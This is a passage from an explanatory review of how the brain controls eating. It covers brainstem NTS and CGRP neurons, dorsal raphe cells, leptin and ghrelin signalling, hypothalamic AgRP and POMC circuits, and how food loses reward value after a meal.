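When mice drank the liquid, most of the responding cells did so within about five seconds. Of these cells, 70 percent were active only while the drink was available, 25 percent remained active afterwards, and 5 percent became active only afterwards. The researchers then gave each mouse the same food by both routes on different days, matching the amount and speed:

| | By mouth | By stomach tube |
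|---|---|---|
| Typical time before a cell responds to the liquid diet | 4.8 seconds | 97 seconds |
| Time for the response to fat to fall by half after feeding stops | 20 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Does activity follow the total amount eaten? | No | Yes |
| Effect of blocking CCK on the response to fat | None | Large reduction |

Food that a mouse swallows also reaches its stomach, so the slow response should have appeared in both cases. The researchers checked whether the food was moving through the gut differently, but found similar amounts of fat in the stomach, intestine and blood with either route. Many NTS cells apparently respond less to the gut while an animal is eating. In a test of both routes, 42 percent of the active cells responded only to the tube, 25 percent only to drinking, and 33 percent to both.

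Ly, Yi and colleagues suggest that inhibitory cells in the NTS may dampen the gut's signals during eating. Eating by mouth may instead change the gut's reflexes and so weaken the signals themselves. GCG cells respond equally to both routes, which is evidence against this second explanation, though other cells may be sensitive to different signals. The mice were restrained, hungry and drinking liquid, so the balance could differ in a mouse that is free to move and eat solid food.

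### Blocking CCK and cutting the vagus

The researchers used devazepide, which blocks the CCK1 receptor, to test whether the NTS response depends on the same gut signal when fat is infused into the stomach as when mice drink it. The drug greatly reduced the response to infused fat, and the infusion no longer made mice eat less afterwards. When mice drank the fat, devazepide had no detectable effect. About 30 percent of cells responded without the drug and 27 percent with it, and the mice drank the same amount.

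This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that devazepide made monkeys eat more. The monkeys ate solid pellets, while the mice drank a pure fat emulsion, so CCK may matter more in some meals than in others. The mouse result shows that an animal can stop eating fat without relying on CCK, but one negative result with one food does not overturn the monkey finding.

Cutting the vagus nerve on one side gave a similar result. Each half of the NTS receives signals mainly from the vagus on its own side, so the surgery removes most of the gut's input to the recorded cells while leaving digestion largely intact. The share of cells that responded to injected CCK fell from 78 to 40 percent, while the share that responded to drinking barely changed, from 62 to 55 percent, though activity faded a little sooner once the drink was gone. Gut signals may therefore prolong a response that signals from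 the mouth and throat have started.

Several signals contribute to the fast response. Stretching the oesophagus with a tube activated 36 percent of the cells, and sweet or nutritious liquids activated more cells than water did. Some cells responded to a tone the mice had learned to associate with food.

The paraventricular hypothalamus, a forebrain area that sends many fibres to the NTS, supplies part of the signal. These fibres became active with each burst of licking at food or sucralose, but not when mice licked a dry spout. Silencing them raised how much solid food the mice ate in a test from 0.17 to 0.31 grams, but didn't change how much water they drank. This input therefore helps to limit eating in an intact mouse, but it can't be essential for ending every meal, because decerebrate rats lack it and still stop eating.

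### Can the fast signals end a meal?

Ly, Yi and colleagues conclude that signals from the stomach and intestine are not the main driver of NTS activity during eating, and their recordings support this well. They also argue that the results challenge the view that gut signals are the main reason meals end. Sham feeding is a problem for this broader claim, because a monkey with an open stomach tube tastes and swallows its food normally but keeps eating.

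The number of cells that carry a signal is also a poor measure of its influence. The 5 percent of responding cells that became active only after drinking might be enough to keep an animal from starting again. Mice have only around 290 GCG cells each, but stimulating them has a strong effect. In the same preprint, fat infused into the stomach satiated mice more than the same amount taken by mouth, which suggests that the slow build-up reduces eating when it occurs.

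Learning may explain why signals from both the mouth and the gut matter. Signals from the mouth stop ending meals when an animal sham feeds repeatedly, so the fast NTS response may be a learned prediction of fullness that fades unless signals from the gut keep reinforcing it.

### The dispute over CGRP cells

CGRP cells in the parabrachial nucleus contribute to illness-like behaviour, and many researchers believe they also help end ordinary meals. Much of the evidence comes from *Parabrachial CGRP neurons control meal termination* (Campos et al., 2016). When the researchers inactivated these cells, mice ate much larger meals, and gut hormones that normally promote satiation no longer reduced their eating. The researchers also found that AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, can delay the end of a meal by inhibiting CGRP cells.

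The mice compensated for their larger meals by eating less often. CCK infusions had the opposite effect in rats, which ate smaller but more frequent meals. *The homeostatic dynamics of feeding behaviour identify novel mechanisms of anorectic agents* reproduced the pattern seen in the mice in a mathematical model by making simulated animals stop at a higher level of fullness. The model matched the mice only if the simulated animals also ate more slowly, so the inactivation may have changed more than the stopping point.

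In the preprint *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They recorded individual CGRP cells while hungry mice drank a liquid diet. About 23 percent of the cells responded to licking, but the response did not grow as the meal went on. In a longer test with repeated access to the drink, only one of 122 cells seemed to become gradually more active.

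Infusing a moderate amount of the diet into the stomach activated 10 percent of the cells, not significantly more than the 6 percent that responded to salt water. A fat emulsion activated 36 percent. Mice came to like a flavour less when the fat infusion followed it, so the stronger response probably reflects discomfort.

The researchers then silenced the cells with light, either at every lick or continuously. Neither method changed how much the mice drank or the size or number of their meals, whether or not they had fasted. The same mice drank more quinine, which is bitter, during silencing, so the light was affecting their behaviour.

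Silencing CGRP cells did disrupt learning. Mice normally avoid a sweet drink if a lithium chloride injection makes them ill after drinking it. When Jarvie and colleagues silenced the cells only during the drinking, before the injection, the mice did not learn to avoid the drink. Food and illness activate largely separate groups of cells, with only 4 percent responding to both, and the animal seems to need both groups to connect a taste with its consequences. Decerebrate rats also fail to learn this avoidance, which makes sense if the learning depends on signals CGRP cells send to the amygdala.

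Campos and colleagues silenced the cells with tetanus toxin, which stops cells from releasing their transmitters over a long period, while Jarvie and colleagues used light during sessions of an hour or two. Jarvie's group suggests that the brain may adapt to a long loss of CGRP signals in ways that alter feeding. The cells may also matter more in conditions the group did not test, since its meal experiments used only liquid food. Light from an implanted fibre may miss some cells that a toxin would reach.

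The learning result suggests another explanation, though a speculative one. A mouse that overeats may feel uncomfortable and learn to stop sooner next time. If long-term silencing prevents this learning, meals could grow over days even though CGRP activity during a meal does not end that meal. A single session of controlling the neurons with light would be too short to reveal the change.

Jarvie and colleagues found that injections of CCK and a GLP-1 drug activated many CGRP cells, but the doses were well above natural levels. The mice in the 2016 experiment may have lost their response to an unusually strong and perhaps unpleasant signal, rather than to the hormones that an ordinary meal releases.

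Brief silencing tests more directly whether CGRP cells end the meal in progress, so the newer result weakens the case that they do. However, it does not account for the larger meals. Using both methods on mice eating the same solid food for several days would be much more informative than either result alone.

### Cells that respond to every bite

In 2025 Srikanta Chowdhury, Alexander Nectow and colleagues described another group of cells that can shrink meals. The cells are in the dorsal raphe, a midbrain area that stays connected to the brainstem in a decerebrate rat. They contain CCK, which here acts as a messenger inside the brain. In *Deep mining in the dorsal raphe*, Röhrdanz, Wulff and Balueva (2025) explain that the cells probably communicate only through peptides such as CCK, without the fast transmitters that most nerve cells use.

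The cells respond to an unusually wide range of signals. The smell of food activates them, as do liquid in the stomach, with or without nutrients, and injections of CCK, amylin, oxytocin and GLP-1. Ghrelin, a stomach hormone that increases eating, quickly silences them. Pain and fear do not activate them, even though both can stop an animal eating. Most of these signals must arrive through other brain areas, because the dorsal raphe has no direct connection to the gut and the cells lack key receptors for the hormones.

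When mice ate from a machine that delivered one pellet at a time, the cells' activity rose with each pellet and returned to baseline in 20 to 30 seconds. Stimulating the cells with light made the mice wait longer between pellets, so they ate smaller meals, but they started meals no less often. In Columbia University's *These Neurons Send Order to Stop Eating*, Chowdhury describes this as a gradual slowing rather than an immediate stop. Stronger stimulation ended meals sooner.

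The effect also outlasted the stimulation. When researchers activated the cells just before offering food, mice began to eat less within minutes, and the effect lasted about half an hour. Slow peptide signals could therefore add up over a meal, with each bite contributing a little before the effect of earlier bites wears off.

A simple equation shows why the speed of fading matters. If *S* is the accumulated signal, *r* is the rate of eating and τ is the time constant of fading, then

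d*S*/d*t* = *r* − *S*/τ

Suppose a mouse eats steadily for ten minutes. If τ is 30 minutes, little of the signal fades during the meal, so *S* ends at about 85 percent of the true total. If τ is 10 seconds, *S* levels off within the first minute and ends at less than 2 percent of the total. *S* then reflects only how fast the mouse is eating.

PRLH cells, whose activity reflects the past ten seconds of intake, are close to the second case. The electrical activity of the dorsal raphe cells also fades too quickly to store a total. If these cells add up bites, the total probably builds up downstream, in the peptides they release or the cells that receive them. Röhrdanz and colleagues treat this as a possibility and note that nobody yet knows how the cells' activity changes behaviour. Nectow goes further and says the cells use all their information "to decide when enough is enough". The evidence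 shows that they can shorten a meal, but not that they alone determine when it ends.

### Where is the running total?

Researchers broadly agree that the brain has several partly overlapping ways to stop a meal. *Appetite controlled by a cholecystokinin nucleus of the solitary tract to hypothalamus* describes a route from NTS cells to the paraventricular hypothalamus that reduces eating without being unpleasant for mice. Li, Butler and colleagues (2026) found paraventricular cells that reduce eating through the parabrachial nucleus, and silencing these cells made mice gain weight. The parabrachial nucleus also contains cells that respond to tasty food and are distinct from the CGRP cells, according to *Identifying Parabrachial Neurons Selectively Regulating Satiety for Highly Palatable Food in Mice*.

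Some brainstem cells work against satiation. In *Opposing GIPR brainstem circuits differentially control feeding behaviour*, Figueredo Burgos, Lopez-Cruz and colleagues (2026) report that cells with receptors for GIP, another gut hormone, reduce eating if they are in the NTS, but weaken satiation and allow animals to overeat if they are in the neighbouring area postrema.

This overlap makes negative results hard to interpret. If a mouse eats a normal meal while its CGRP neurons are silenced, those neurons may play no part in ending the meal, or other routes may compensate. Silencing two routes at once would help distinguish these explanations.

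Researchers don't agree on how the brain keeps track of the amount eaten. It may not need to store a total, because the stomach holds most of the meal and GCG cells could respond to how much it is stretched. Stretch would be an imperfect measure of the amount eaten, since some food leaves the stomach during the meal and a litre of soup stretches it as much as a litre of cream.

The brainstem may also be able to remember recent bites. *Reward comparison in chronic decerebrate rats* (1997) found that decerebrate rats licked more for strong sugar solution than for weak, but only when they received both in the same session, so the isolated brainstem can hold some information about what the animal has just tasted. Because decerebrate rats end meals at a normal size, the brainstem must also have access to an adequate measure of intake, even if an intact animal keeps one in its forebrain too.

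Sham feeding, in which food drains out of the stomach as the mouse swallows it, could distinguish between the two main candidates. Cells that respond to stomach stretch should stay inactive, while a signal that builds with each bite should keep growing. Recording GCG and dorsal raphe cells in the same sham-feeding mouse, and measuring how much peptide the dorsal raphe cells release, would show which signal rises and whether the mouse stops eating when it does.

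## How do leptin, ghrelin and the hypothalamus match appetite to the body's reserves?

After a fast, an intact rat eats more than its empty stomach alone would explain, but a decerebrate rat does not. The forebrain must therefore receive information about the body's energy reserves, most of which are fat. Much of this information comes from leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. The stomach releases more of another hormone, ghrelin, when an animal has not eaten for some time. Both hormones act on the arcuate nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. It contains AgRP neurons, which drive eating, and POMC neurons, which mostly reduce eating over hours and days.

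### Joining the blood of obese and normal mice

In 1950 researchers described an inherited form of extreme obesity in mice. By ten months of age the affected mice weighed about 90 grams and their normal littermates about 29, according to *Role of the blood–brain barrier in the evolution of feeding and cognition*. The obese mice had two faulty copies of a gene called *ob*, so they became known as ob/ob mice. A second strain, the db/db mouse, followed in 1966. It had two faulty copies of a different gene, and it also overate, grew fat and developed severe diabetes.

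Douglas Coleman, at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, tested whether something in the blood explained these defects. He used parabiosis, an operation that joins two animals so that substances in the blood pass between them. G. R. Hervey had done this with rats in 1959, after damaging part of the hypothalamus in one rat of each pair. The damaged rat became obese. Its partner lost interest in food and became much thinner, as *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* recounts. The obese rat's blood apparently contained a signal that reduces eating, but only the rat with an intact hypothalamus could respond to it.

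Coleman joined the two obese strains to normal mice and to each other. *Obesity-Associated Cancers* and *The Role of Leptin in the Development of Energy Homeostatic Systems* describe the results:

| Pair | Result | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| db/db and normal | The normal mouse lost weight, and the db/db mouse did not change | db/db blood contains a lot of a factor that reduces eating, but db/db mice cannot respond to it |
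| db/db and ob/ob | The ob/ob mouse stopped eating and rapidly lost weight, and the db/db mouse did not change | ob/ob mice can respond to the factor |
| ob/ob and normal | The ob/ob mouse ate less | Normal blood contains the factor, and ob/ob mice have too little of it |

In 1973 Coleman concluded that ob/ob mice make too little of a "satiety factor", while db/db mice make it but cannot respond to it. This would explain why db/db blood had such a strong effect on other mice. If fat tissue produces the factor, a mouse that cannot respond to it will keep gaining fat and producing more of the factor.

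Coleman could not identify the factor, because hormones circulate at very low concentrations. Flier (2018) recalls in *Starvation in the Midst of Plenty* that many researchers remained unconvinced, partly because results from joined animals are hard to interpret. Scientists published more than 1,000 papers on the two strains before anyone found the *ob* gene.

### Finding the missing hormone

Jeffrey Friedman and Rudolph Leibel began looking for the gene at Rockefeller University in 1986. They did not know what it produced, so they gradually narrowed down its location by breeding large numbers of mice and tracking which stretches of chromosome the obese ones had in common. In December 1994 Yiying Zhang, Friedman and colleagues reported that they had found it. Fat cells use the gene to make a hormone, which Friedman's group named leptin, from the Greek word for thin.

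In 1995 the group reported that two weeks of daily leptin injections cut the weight of ob/ob mice by about 30 percent. The mice ate less and used more energy. The injections had no effect on db/db mice, as expected from Coleman's inference. The *db* gene turned out to be the gene for the leptin receptor.

A very small number of people also lack leptin, and treatment works extremely well for them. Flier describes a child who weighed 42 kilograms at the age of three and, after leptin treatment, 32 kilograms at seven. *When Leptin Is Not There* reports that another patient lost 16.4 kilograms of fat in 12 months. A third patient lost 10.7 kilograms over 36 months, although doctors had to adjust the dose because of antibodies against the injected hormone.

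Treatment can work in adults too. *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency* (2025) describes two women in their twenties with severe obesity, intense hunger and no detectable leptin. After a year on metreleptin, a manufactured form of leptin, one sister's body mass index fell from 59 to 38 and the other's from 60 to 48. Their periods also returned. The study had no control group, but both women had been severely obese since childhood, so changes this large are unlikely to be a coincidence.

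People with a faulty leptin receptor resemble the db/db mouse. Even very high doses of leptin do not reduce their hunger, according to *Leptin Receptor b (LEPRb) Mutations Disrupt Hypothalamic Control of the Reproductive Axis* (2026). A normal human appetite therefore depends on leptin reaching a working receptor. This does not show whether leptin above the normal level reduces appetite further.

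### Why extra leptin does little for most people with obesity

Almost all people with obesity have high leptin, because the hormone rises with body fat. Early researchers still had reason to hope that more would help, because many people with type 2 diabetes have high insulin and respond poorly to it, yet extra insulin lowers their blood sugar. But the one large trial of leptin for human obesity, run by the biotechnology company Amgen, failed. *Precision Pharmacotherapy for Childhood Obesity*, a review from October 2026, still concludes that extra leptin is not a general treatment for obesity.

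People with low leptin may be an exception. When researchers reanalysed Amgen's data about 20 years later, they found that the 10% of participants with the lowest leptin had lost more weight over 26 weeks than those on placebo. The effect was largest in the lowest 1%. The researchers chose these groups long after the trial, so a new trial would have to confirm the result.

One explanation for the general failure is leptin resistance, in which the brain becomes less sensitive to the hormone. Leptin may cross less effectively from the blood into the brain. It also makes its target cells produce SOCS3, a protein that inhibits leptin signalling. In mice, SOCS3 seems to limit how well high leptin can prevent obesity. But Flier notes that nobody has found genetic evidence that SOCS3 or any similar molecule causes leptin resistance in people with obesity.

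The other explanation is that leptin mainly signals starvation. When an animal fasts, leptin falls within hours, long before the animal has used much of its fat. In 1996 Rexford Ahima, Flier and colleagues gave fasted mice enough leptin to prevent this fall. Fasting normally disrupts reproductive, thyroid and stress hormones, but these changes were much smaller in the treated mice. The treated mice were just as short of food as the untreated ones, so the fall in leptin must have caused much of the usual response. *Hypothalamic obesity*, a review from May 2026, also describes defence against starvation as leptin's primary role.

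Flier argues that leptin's effect changes mostly between the low levels of starvation and the levels of a well-fed person, and then flattens out. An equation with invented numbers shows what this would mean. If *L* is the leptin level, with 1 as normal, and *K* is the level that produces half the maximum effect, then

effect = *L*² / (*L*² + *K*²)

If *K* is 0.5, a normal leptin level produces 80 percent of the maximum effect. If fasting cuts leptin to a quarter of normal, the effect falls to 20 percent. If obesity raises leptin to four times normal, the effect rises only to 98 percent, and doubling leptin again with injections adds about one percentage point. The brain would therefore respond strongly to a loss of fat but hardly at all to a large gain.

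Much as this account predicts, people who have lost weight become hungrier, and their energy use falls by more than the change in their bodies would explain. This resembles the condition of ob/ob mice. Flier cites research in which restoring leptin to its earlier level after weight loss partly reversed such changes. *Impaired Leptin Signalling in Obesity* describes a comparison between leptin-deficient patients on leptin and people with normal leptin genes, all of whom had lost about 15 kilograms. The people with normal leptin genes used less energy than expected for their new size, but the leptin-treated patients did not.

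The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence for each differs between species. Lean mice lose weight when researchers infuse extra leptin, but mice that have become obese on a fatty diet barely respond to injections, which suggests that they have lost some sensitivity to the hormone. Nobody has clearly shown that extra leptin causes marked weight loss in people, even lean ones, so a poor response in someone with obesity may not mean that they have lost any sensitivity.

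High leptin still has some effect in obesity, since people with ordinary obesity are far less obese than people with no leptin. But the human evidence is more consistent with leptin signalling starvation than with it strongly limiting weight gain. Researchers also disagree about whether the brain defends a particular weight.

### Ghrelin can raise hunger, but mice manage without it

Ghrelin is the only known gut hormone that increases appetite. Sun and colleagues note that it rises during fasting and falls rapidly after eating. In 2001 David Cummings and colleagues found that ghrelin in people's blood nearly doubled just before each meal and reached its lowest level within an hour after eating. The volunteers ate at set times, so the rise could reflect learned mealtimes as well as an empty stomach.

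Giving ghrelin makes people eat more. In 2001, Alison Wren and colleagues infused it into nine healthy volunteers, who then ate 28 percent more at a buffet. In mice, ghrelin acts quickly on the arcuate nucleus. *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2015) reports fibre photometry recordings from AgRP neurons in which the calcium signal began to rise about half a minute after a ghrelin injection and was 71 percent higher at five minutes. The signal from POMC neurons fell by about half. The dose was well above natural levels, so these figures don't show how much ghrelin changes the activity of these neurons before an ordinary meal.

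Ghrelin does not appear to be essential for hunger in mice. In 2003 Roy Smith's group reported that mice without the ghrelin gene grew normally, ate normal amounts and responded normally to a fast. These mice had never had ghrelin, so other systems might have compensated during development. But in 2014 researchers destroyed most of the ghrelin-producing cells in adult mice, and the mice still did not eat less or lose weight.

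Losing ghrelin affects eating much less than losing leptin. An animal without leptin behaves as if it is starving, while one without ghrelin apparently has enough other signals to become hungry at about the right time. An empty gut stops releasing the hormones that reduce eating, and leptin falls during a longer fast, so hunger can return without ghrelin.

### One receptor, two opposing messengers

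The blood-brain barrier is unusually leaky near the arcuate nucleus, so hormones can easily reach the cells in that nucleus. POMC neurons are named after pro-opiomelanocortin, a large protein they cut into smaller messengers. One of these, alpha-MSH, activates the melanocortin-4 receptor (MC4R) on cells in other brain areas, including the paraventricular hypothalamus. When the receptor is active, an animal eats less and uses more energy.

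AgRP neurons send fibres to many of the same areas. They release agouti-related peptide (AgRP), which also binds to MC4R but has the opposite effect. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* describes it as an inverse agonist. This means it blocks alpha-MSH and also reduces the receptor's low baseline activity.

AgRP neurons also release GABA and neuropeptide Y (NPY). GABA is a fast transmitter that inhibits POMC neurons and cells in the paraventricular hypothalamus that reduce eating. NPY acts through its own receptors and makes animals eat more.

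During a fast, leptin falls and ghrelin rises. AgRP neurons become more active and POMC neurons less active. More AgRP and less alpha-MSH then reach MC4R, so the receptor becomes less active and appetite increases. As the animal eats and rebuilds its reserves, these changes reverse, which completes the negative feedback loop.

Human mutations provide strong evidence for the last part of this chain. In 2003 Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues found harmful MC4R mutations in 29 of 500 people whose severe obesity had begun in childhood. The worse a person's version of the receptor worked in laboratory cells, the more that person ate at a test meal.

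The effects of setmelanotide, a drug that activates MC4R directly, support the order of the steps. In a trial published in 2020, five of 11 people with a faulty leptin receptor lost at least a tenth of their weight in about a year on the drug. Leptin does not help such people, so the drug must act after the step their mutation disrupts.

A simple balance between AgRP and POMC neurons may not fully explain appetite. *Hypothalamic regulation of sepsis-associated anorexia*, an April 2026 review, cites an experiment by de Solis and colleagues and concludes that promoting eating requires both active AgRP neurons and inhibited POMC neurons. This seems to conflict with the finding that activating AgRP neurons alone is enough to make a well-fed mouse eat. But AgRP neurons inhibit POMC neurons, so activating them may produce both changes.

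### What happens without AgRP neurons

Adult mice often stop eating and starve when researchers destroy their AgRP neurons, but mice that lose these neurons as newborns later eat almost normally. Some of the neurons' connections, including those to the paraventricular hypothalamus, do not form until about a week after birth, so a young brain may still be able to develop other ways of driving eating.

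The result in adults is not entirely consistent. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (2025) notes that some studies do not find reduced eating after the cells are gone. According to *NPY mediates the rapid feeding and glucose metabolism regulatory functions* (2020), mice without AgRP neurons starve because the illness-related CGRP cells, which AgRP neurons normally inhibit, become overactive. The mice may therefore refuse food partly because they feel ill, not only because they lack hunger.

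Removing AgRP and NPY has much less effect than removing the neurons that release them. Mice born without AgRP, NPY or both eat normally, even after a fast. These mice still have GABA, and they too had time to compensate during development.

### Hunger cells quieten before the first bite

In 2015 three groups recorded AgRP neurons in awake mice and found that they respond much faster than most researchers had thought. The earlier view was that the cells followed the slow rise and fall of hormones and nutrients in the blood, gradually becoming less active after an animal ate.

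Chen and colleagues fasted mice overnight and then gave them a pellet of ordinary food. The AgRP signal began to fall as soon as the food appeared and was 37 percent lower five minutes later. Video showed that 96 percent of the fall came before the first bite. The signal from POMC neurons rose, with 85 percent of the rise coming before eating. A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect on AgRP neurons.

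The response depended on the food and on how hungry the mouse was. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54 percent in fasted mice. In well-fed mice, ordinary food had no effect, but peanut butter still lowered the signal by 24 percent. The mice responded to chocolate the first time they saw it and more quickly with practice, so learning seems to speed up a reaction that is partly there from the start.

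The fall in the AgRP signal does not last if the mouse cannot eat. When the researchers hid peanut butter under the cage, where mice could only smell it, the signal dipped slightly and returned to its starting level within eight minutes. When they offered food for two minutes and took it away, the signal, which had fallen in about 15 seconds, took more than four minutes to recover.

Beutler, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of Gut-Brain Communication Underlying Hunger*, showed fasted mice chocolate that was caged so they could not eat it. The AgRP signal was 20 percent below its starting level after five minutes but only 7 percent below after 20 minutes, even though the chocolate was still there. When the mice could eat the chocolate, the signal stayed about 25 percent below its starting level and did not recover when the researchers took the rest away.

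The anticipatory fall in AgRP activity lasts only if the gut then detects calories. When mice in an experiment by Nicholas Betley's group ate a calorie-free gel, the activity fell for only about 200 seconds, as Neuroscience News reported in *Shutting Off Hunger's Alarm System*.

### How the gut confirms the prediction

Beutler and colleagues also infused food straight into the stomach. Sugar, fat and protein all lowered AgRP activity, and solutions with more calories lowered it more. Water and the calorie-free sweetener sucralose did not lower it. GCG cells in the brainstem, by contrast, respond mainly to stretch. The brain therefore seems to receive separate information about how full the stomach is and how many calories have arrived.

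Stretch may still affect AgRP neurons under some conditions. Sun and colleagues describe experiments in which artificially stimulating the gut's stretch-sensing vagal fibres lowered AgRP activity. This stimulation may have been stronger than any the water infusion produced.

A rise in blood sugar could not explain the effect of food in the stomach. Fat and protein did not raise blood sugar, and glucose injected into the abdomen lowered AgRP activity only briefly, even though blood sugar stayed high for at least half an hour. Gut hormones are better candidates. The effect of injected CCK peaked after about three minutes and then wore off, while the effect of PYY took more than 20 minutes to peak. Together they lowered AgRP activity quickly and kept it low. Leptin did not change AgRP activity during a short recording, and its effect developed only over hours.

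The size of the first, anticipatory fall in AgRP activity also partly predicts how much a mouse then eats. Beutler and colleagues infused mice with different nutrients and then gave them ordinary food. The more AgRP activity fell when the food appeared, the more the mouse ate in the next 20 minutes. The size of the fall accounted for 36 percent of the variation in intake.

Ghrelin may help adjust the prediction to the animal's needs. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* (2023) tested mice whose AgRP neurons lacked the ghrelin receptor. When these mice were well fed, their AgRP activity seemed to fall less than usual at the appearance of peanut butter, but the difference in the first minute was only a trend.

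Other brain areas also respond to food before an animal eats it. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* (2025) identifies a pathway in mice through which the smell of food reduces later eating. The smell can apparently begin to limit a meal even though it often makes people want to eat.

### What keeps a mouse eating?

Activating AgRP neurons makes mice eat, yet the 2015 recordings showed that in a natural meal these neurons become much less active before the mouse takes its first bite. If their activity is hunger, it is hard to see why the mouse goes on to eat.

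Chen and colleagues suggested that the cells mainly drive the search for food. Their activity falls when a mouse finds food, so the mouse stops searching and can start to eat. This does not explain what motivates the mouse to eat the food it has found.

AgRP neurons may not become completely quiet. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* (Mandelblat-Cerf, Ramesh and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from individual cells, made with fine wires. In mice with free access to food, AgRP neurons fired about 1.4 times a second in the morning, when the mice had recently eaten, and 7.6 times a second in the afternoon. In hungry mice, firing dropped when food became available but stayed above the level of well-fed mice throughout the meal. The remaining activity could keep the mouse eating. It would be easy to miss with photometry, which does not show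 how often each cell fires.

Another possibility is that AgRP neurons produce a signal that persists after their activity falls. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) activated the cells with light in well-fed mice, then switched the light off as food arrived, which roughly copied the natural pattern. After an hour of stimulation, the mice ate almost as much as they would after an overnight fast. Even one minute of stimulation raised intake over the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The mice also worked hard for food by pressing a lever.

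This effect built up over about 30 minutes of stimulation and was only modestly weaker if the mice then had to wait half an hour for food. By contrast, when the researchers activated neurons that drive drinking and stopped before offering water, the mice drank no more than usual.

### NPY makes hunger last

In *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019) looked for the messenger responsible. They repeated the experiment in mice that lacked NPY, mice whose AgRP neurons could not release GABA, and mice in which AgRP could not act normally on melanocortin receptors. Stimulation before the meal increased eating in the last two groups but had no effect in mice without NPY. The effect returned when the researchers restored NPY to AgRP neurons alone.

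They also gave mice constant access to food and switched the light stimulation on and off every two minutes. Normal mice ate as much with the light off as with it on. Mice without NPY ate while the light was on and stopped within seconds when it went off. NPY therefore seems to sustain hunger through pauses in AgRP neuron activity.

The researchers estimate that this lasting hunger takes about four minutes to develop and 47 minutes to decay. If it decays exponentially with a time constant of τ = 47 minutes, the fraction left after *t* minutes is

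e^(−*t*/τ)

After a ten-minute meal, 81 percent of the signal would remain. The signal would last long enough to keep the mouse eating but fade too slowly to explain why the mouse stops. Signals from the mouth and gut would have to overcome hunger that is still strong.

The NPY explanation fits the stimulation experiments well, but it is harder to apply to normal eating. Mice that have never had NPY eat roughly normal amounts, so something else can sustain their meals. They may have compensated during development, or the low firing that Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues recorded may be enough. The type of stimulation also matters. When Chen and colleagues activated AgRP neurons with a drug while food was available, mice without NPY still ate more over two hours. The 2020 study of NPY found no such increase in the first hour, so NPY may matter most for starting to eat quickly. Blocking NPY release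 from adult AgRP neurons during an ordinary meal would test the explanation more directly.

### Is hunger unpleasant, or does it make food better?

AgRP neurons could make an animal eat because their activity is unpleasant and the animal learns that food relieves it. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), from Scott Sternson's laboratory, found that mice avoided having these neurons activated. Such learning would also explain why an animal still eats after the neurons quieten, since it would have learned that the unpleasant feeling returns if it doesn't eat.

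In 2016, Chen and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. They found that activating the neurons could reinforce behaviour and made food more rewarding for some time afterwards. The mice ate after their first stimulation, so they did not need to learn that food would relieve its effects. Both groups may be right about different situations. Hunger may be unpleasant for a mouse with no food nearby, while the same neural activity just before a meal may mostly make the food more attractive. Neither experiment settles this, and mice cannot report whether they feel hungry.

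AgRP neurons may also influence eating from moment to moment during a meal, even though their largest change comes before it. *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food*, a preprint, describes neurons in the dorsomedial hypothalamus, just above the arcuate nucleus, that inhibit AgRP neurons. These inhibitory neurons became active each time a mouse ate, and AgRP activity dipped at the same moments. The taste of food drove much of this response.

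### Diet can change the response

Obesity weakens some of this feedback. *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat* (2020) found that fat in the gut has less effect on AgRP neurons in obese mice. A fatty meal would do less to quieten these cells, which might make it easier to overeat. But the weaker response could be a result of obesity rather than a cause of it.

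*Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* (2025) provides some evidence that AgRP responses can change before obesity develops. The researchers exposed young mice to smells and tastes associated with fat, then recorded their AgRP neurons in adulthood. Before the mice had eaten a high-fat diet, these neurons already responded to food and hormones much as they do in obese mice. On the high-fat diet, these mice became obese and gained more weight than mice without the early exposure. The altered AgRP response may have contributed to this, but the early exposure could also have affected weight in other ways, and the recordings alone cannot separate the two.

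## Why does food become less rewarding after eating?

If hunger makes food more rewarding, eating should make it less so, and experiments on people, monkeys and rodents show that it does. Reward value is how much an animal will work for, choose or enjoy something at a given moment. Because this value falls during a meal, gut signals that inhibit swallowing may not be the only reason an animal stops eating. How far the value falls depends on the food, which helps to explain why people who can't finish their main course still eat dessert.

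### When sugar stops tasting good

In 1971 the physiologist Michel Cabanac reported that people's enjoyment of a sweet taste depends on what they have recently eaten. Volunteers rated a sugar solution as pleasant before a dose of glucose, but later rated the same solution as unpleasant. Cabanac called this effect alliesthesia, meaning changed sensation.

*Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (Rolls, Rolls and colleagues, 1981) describes follow-up experiments in which 50 grams of glucose made sweet tastes less pleasant but did not have this effect on salt solutions. Sweet tastes became less pleasant whether people swallowed the glucose or received it through a stomach tube, so the effect did not depend on tasting it. After a meal, people also liked the smell of food less, but their opinion of other smells did not change.

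Cabanac argued that pleasure reflects what the body needs. His view is supported by the finding that people who had dieted for a long time did not show alliesthesia, the change in a food's pleasantness with hunger or fullness (Berridge, 1991, *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety*). Some experiments failed to find alliesthesia at all, but many others replicated it.

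Calories can't be the only cause, though. *How flavour and appearance affect human feeding* cites a 1972 experiment in which cyclamate, a calorie-free sweetener, made sugar solutions less pleasant almost as effectively as glucose did. Glucose delivered by stomach tube bypasses the mouth, and cyclamate provides no energy, so apparently either the gut or the mouth can produce the change.

### The food just eaten loses the most appeal

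Barbara Rolls, a psychologist then at Oxford, told Marion Hetherington (2020) in *Barbara Rolls and Sensory Specific Satiety and Variety* that she had suspected a food's sensory qualities mattered more than the body's need for nutrients. Her colleague Edmund Rolls had similarly noticed that some cells in a monkey's hypothalamus stopped responding to a food once the monkey was full of it, but still responded to other foods.

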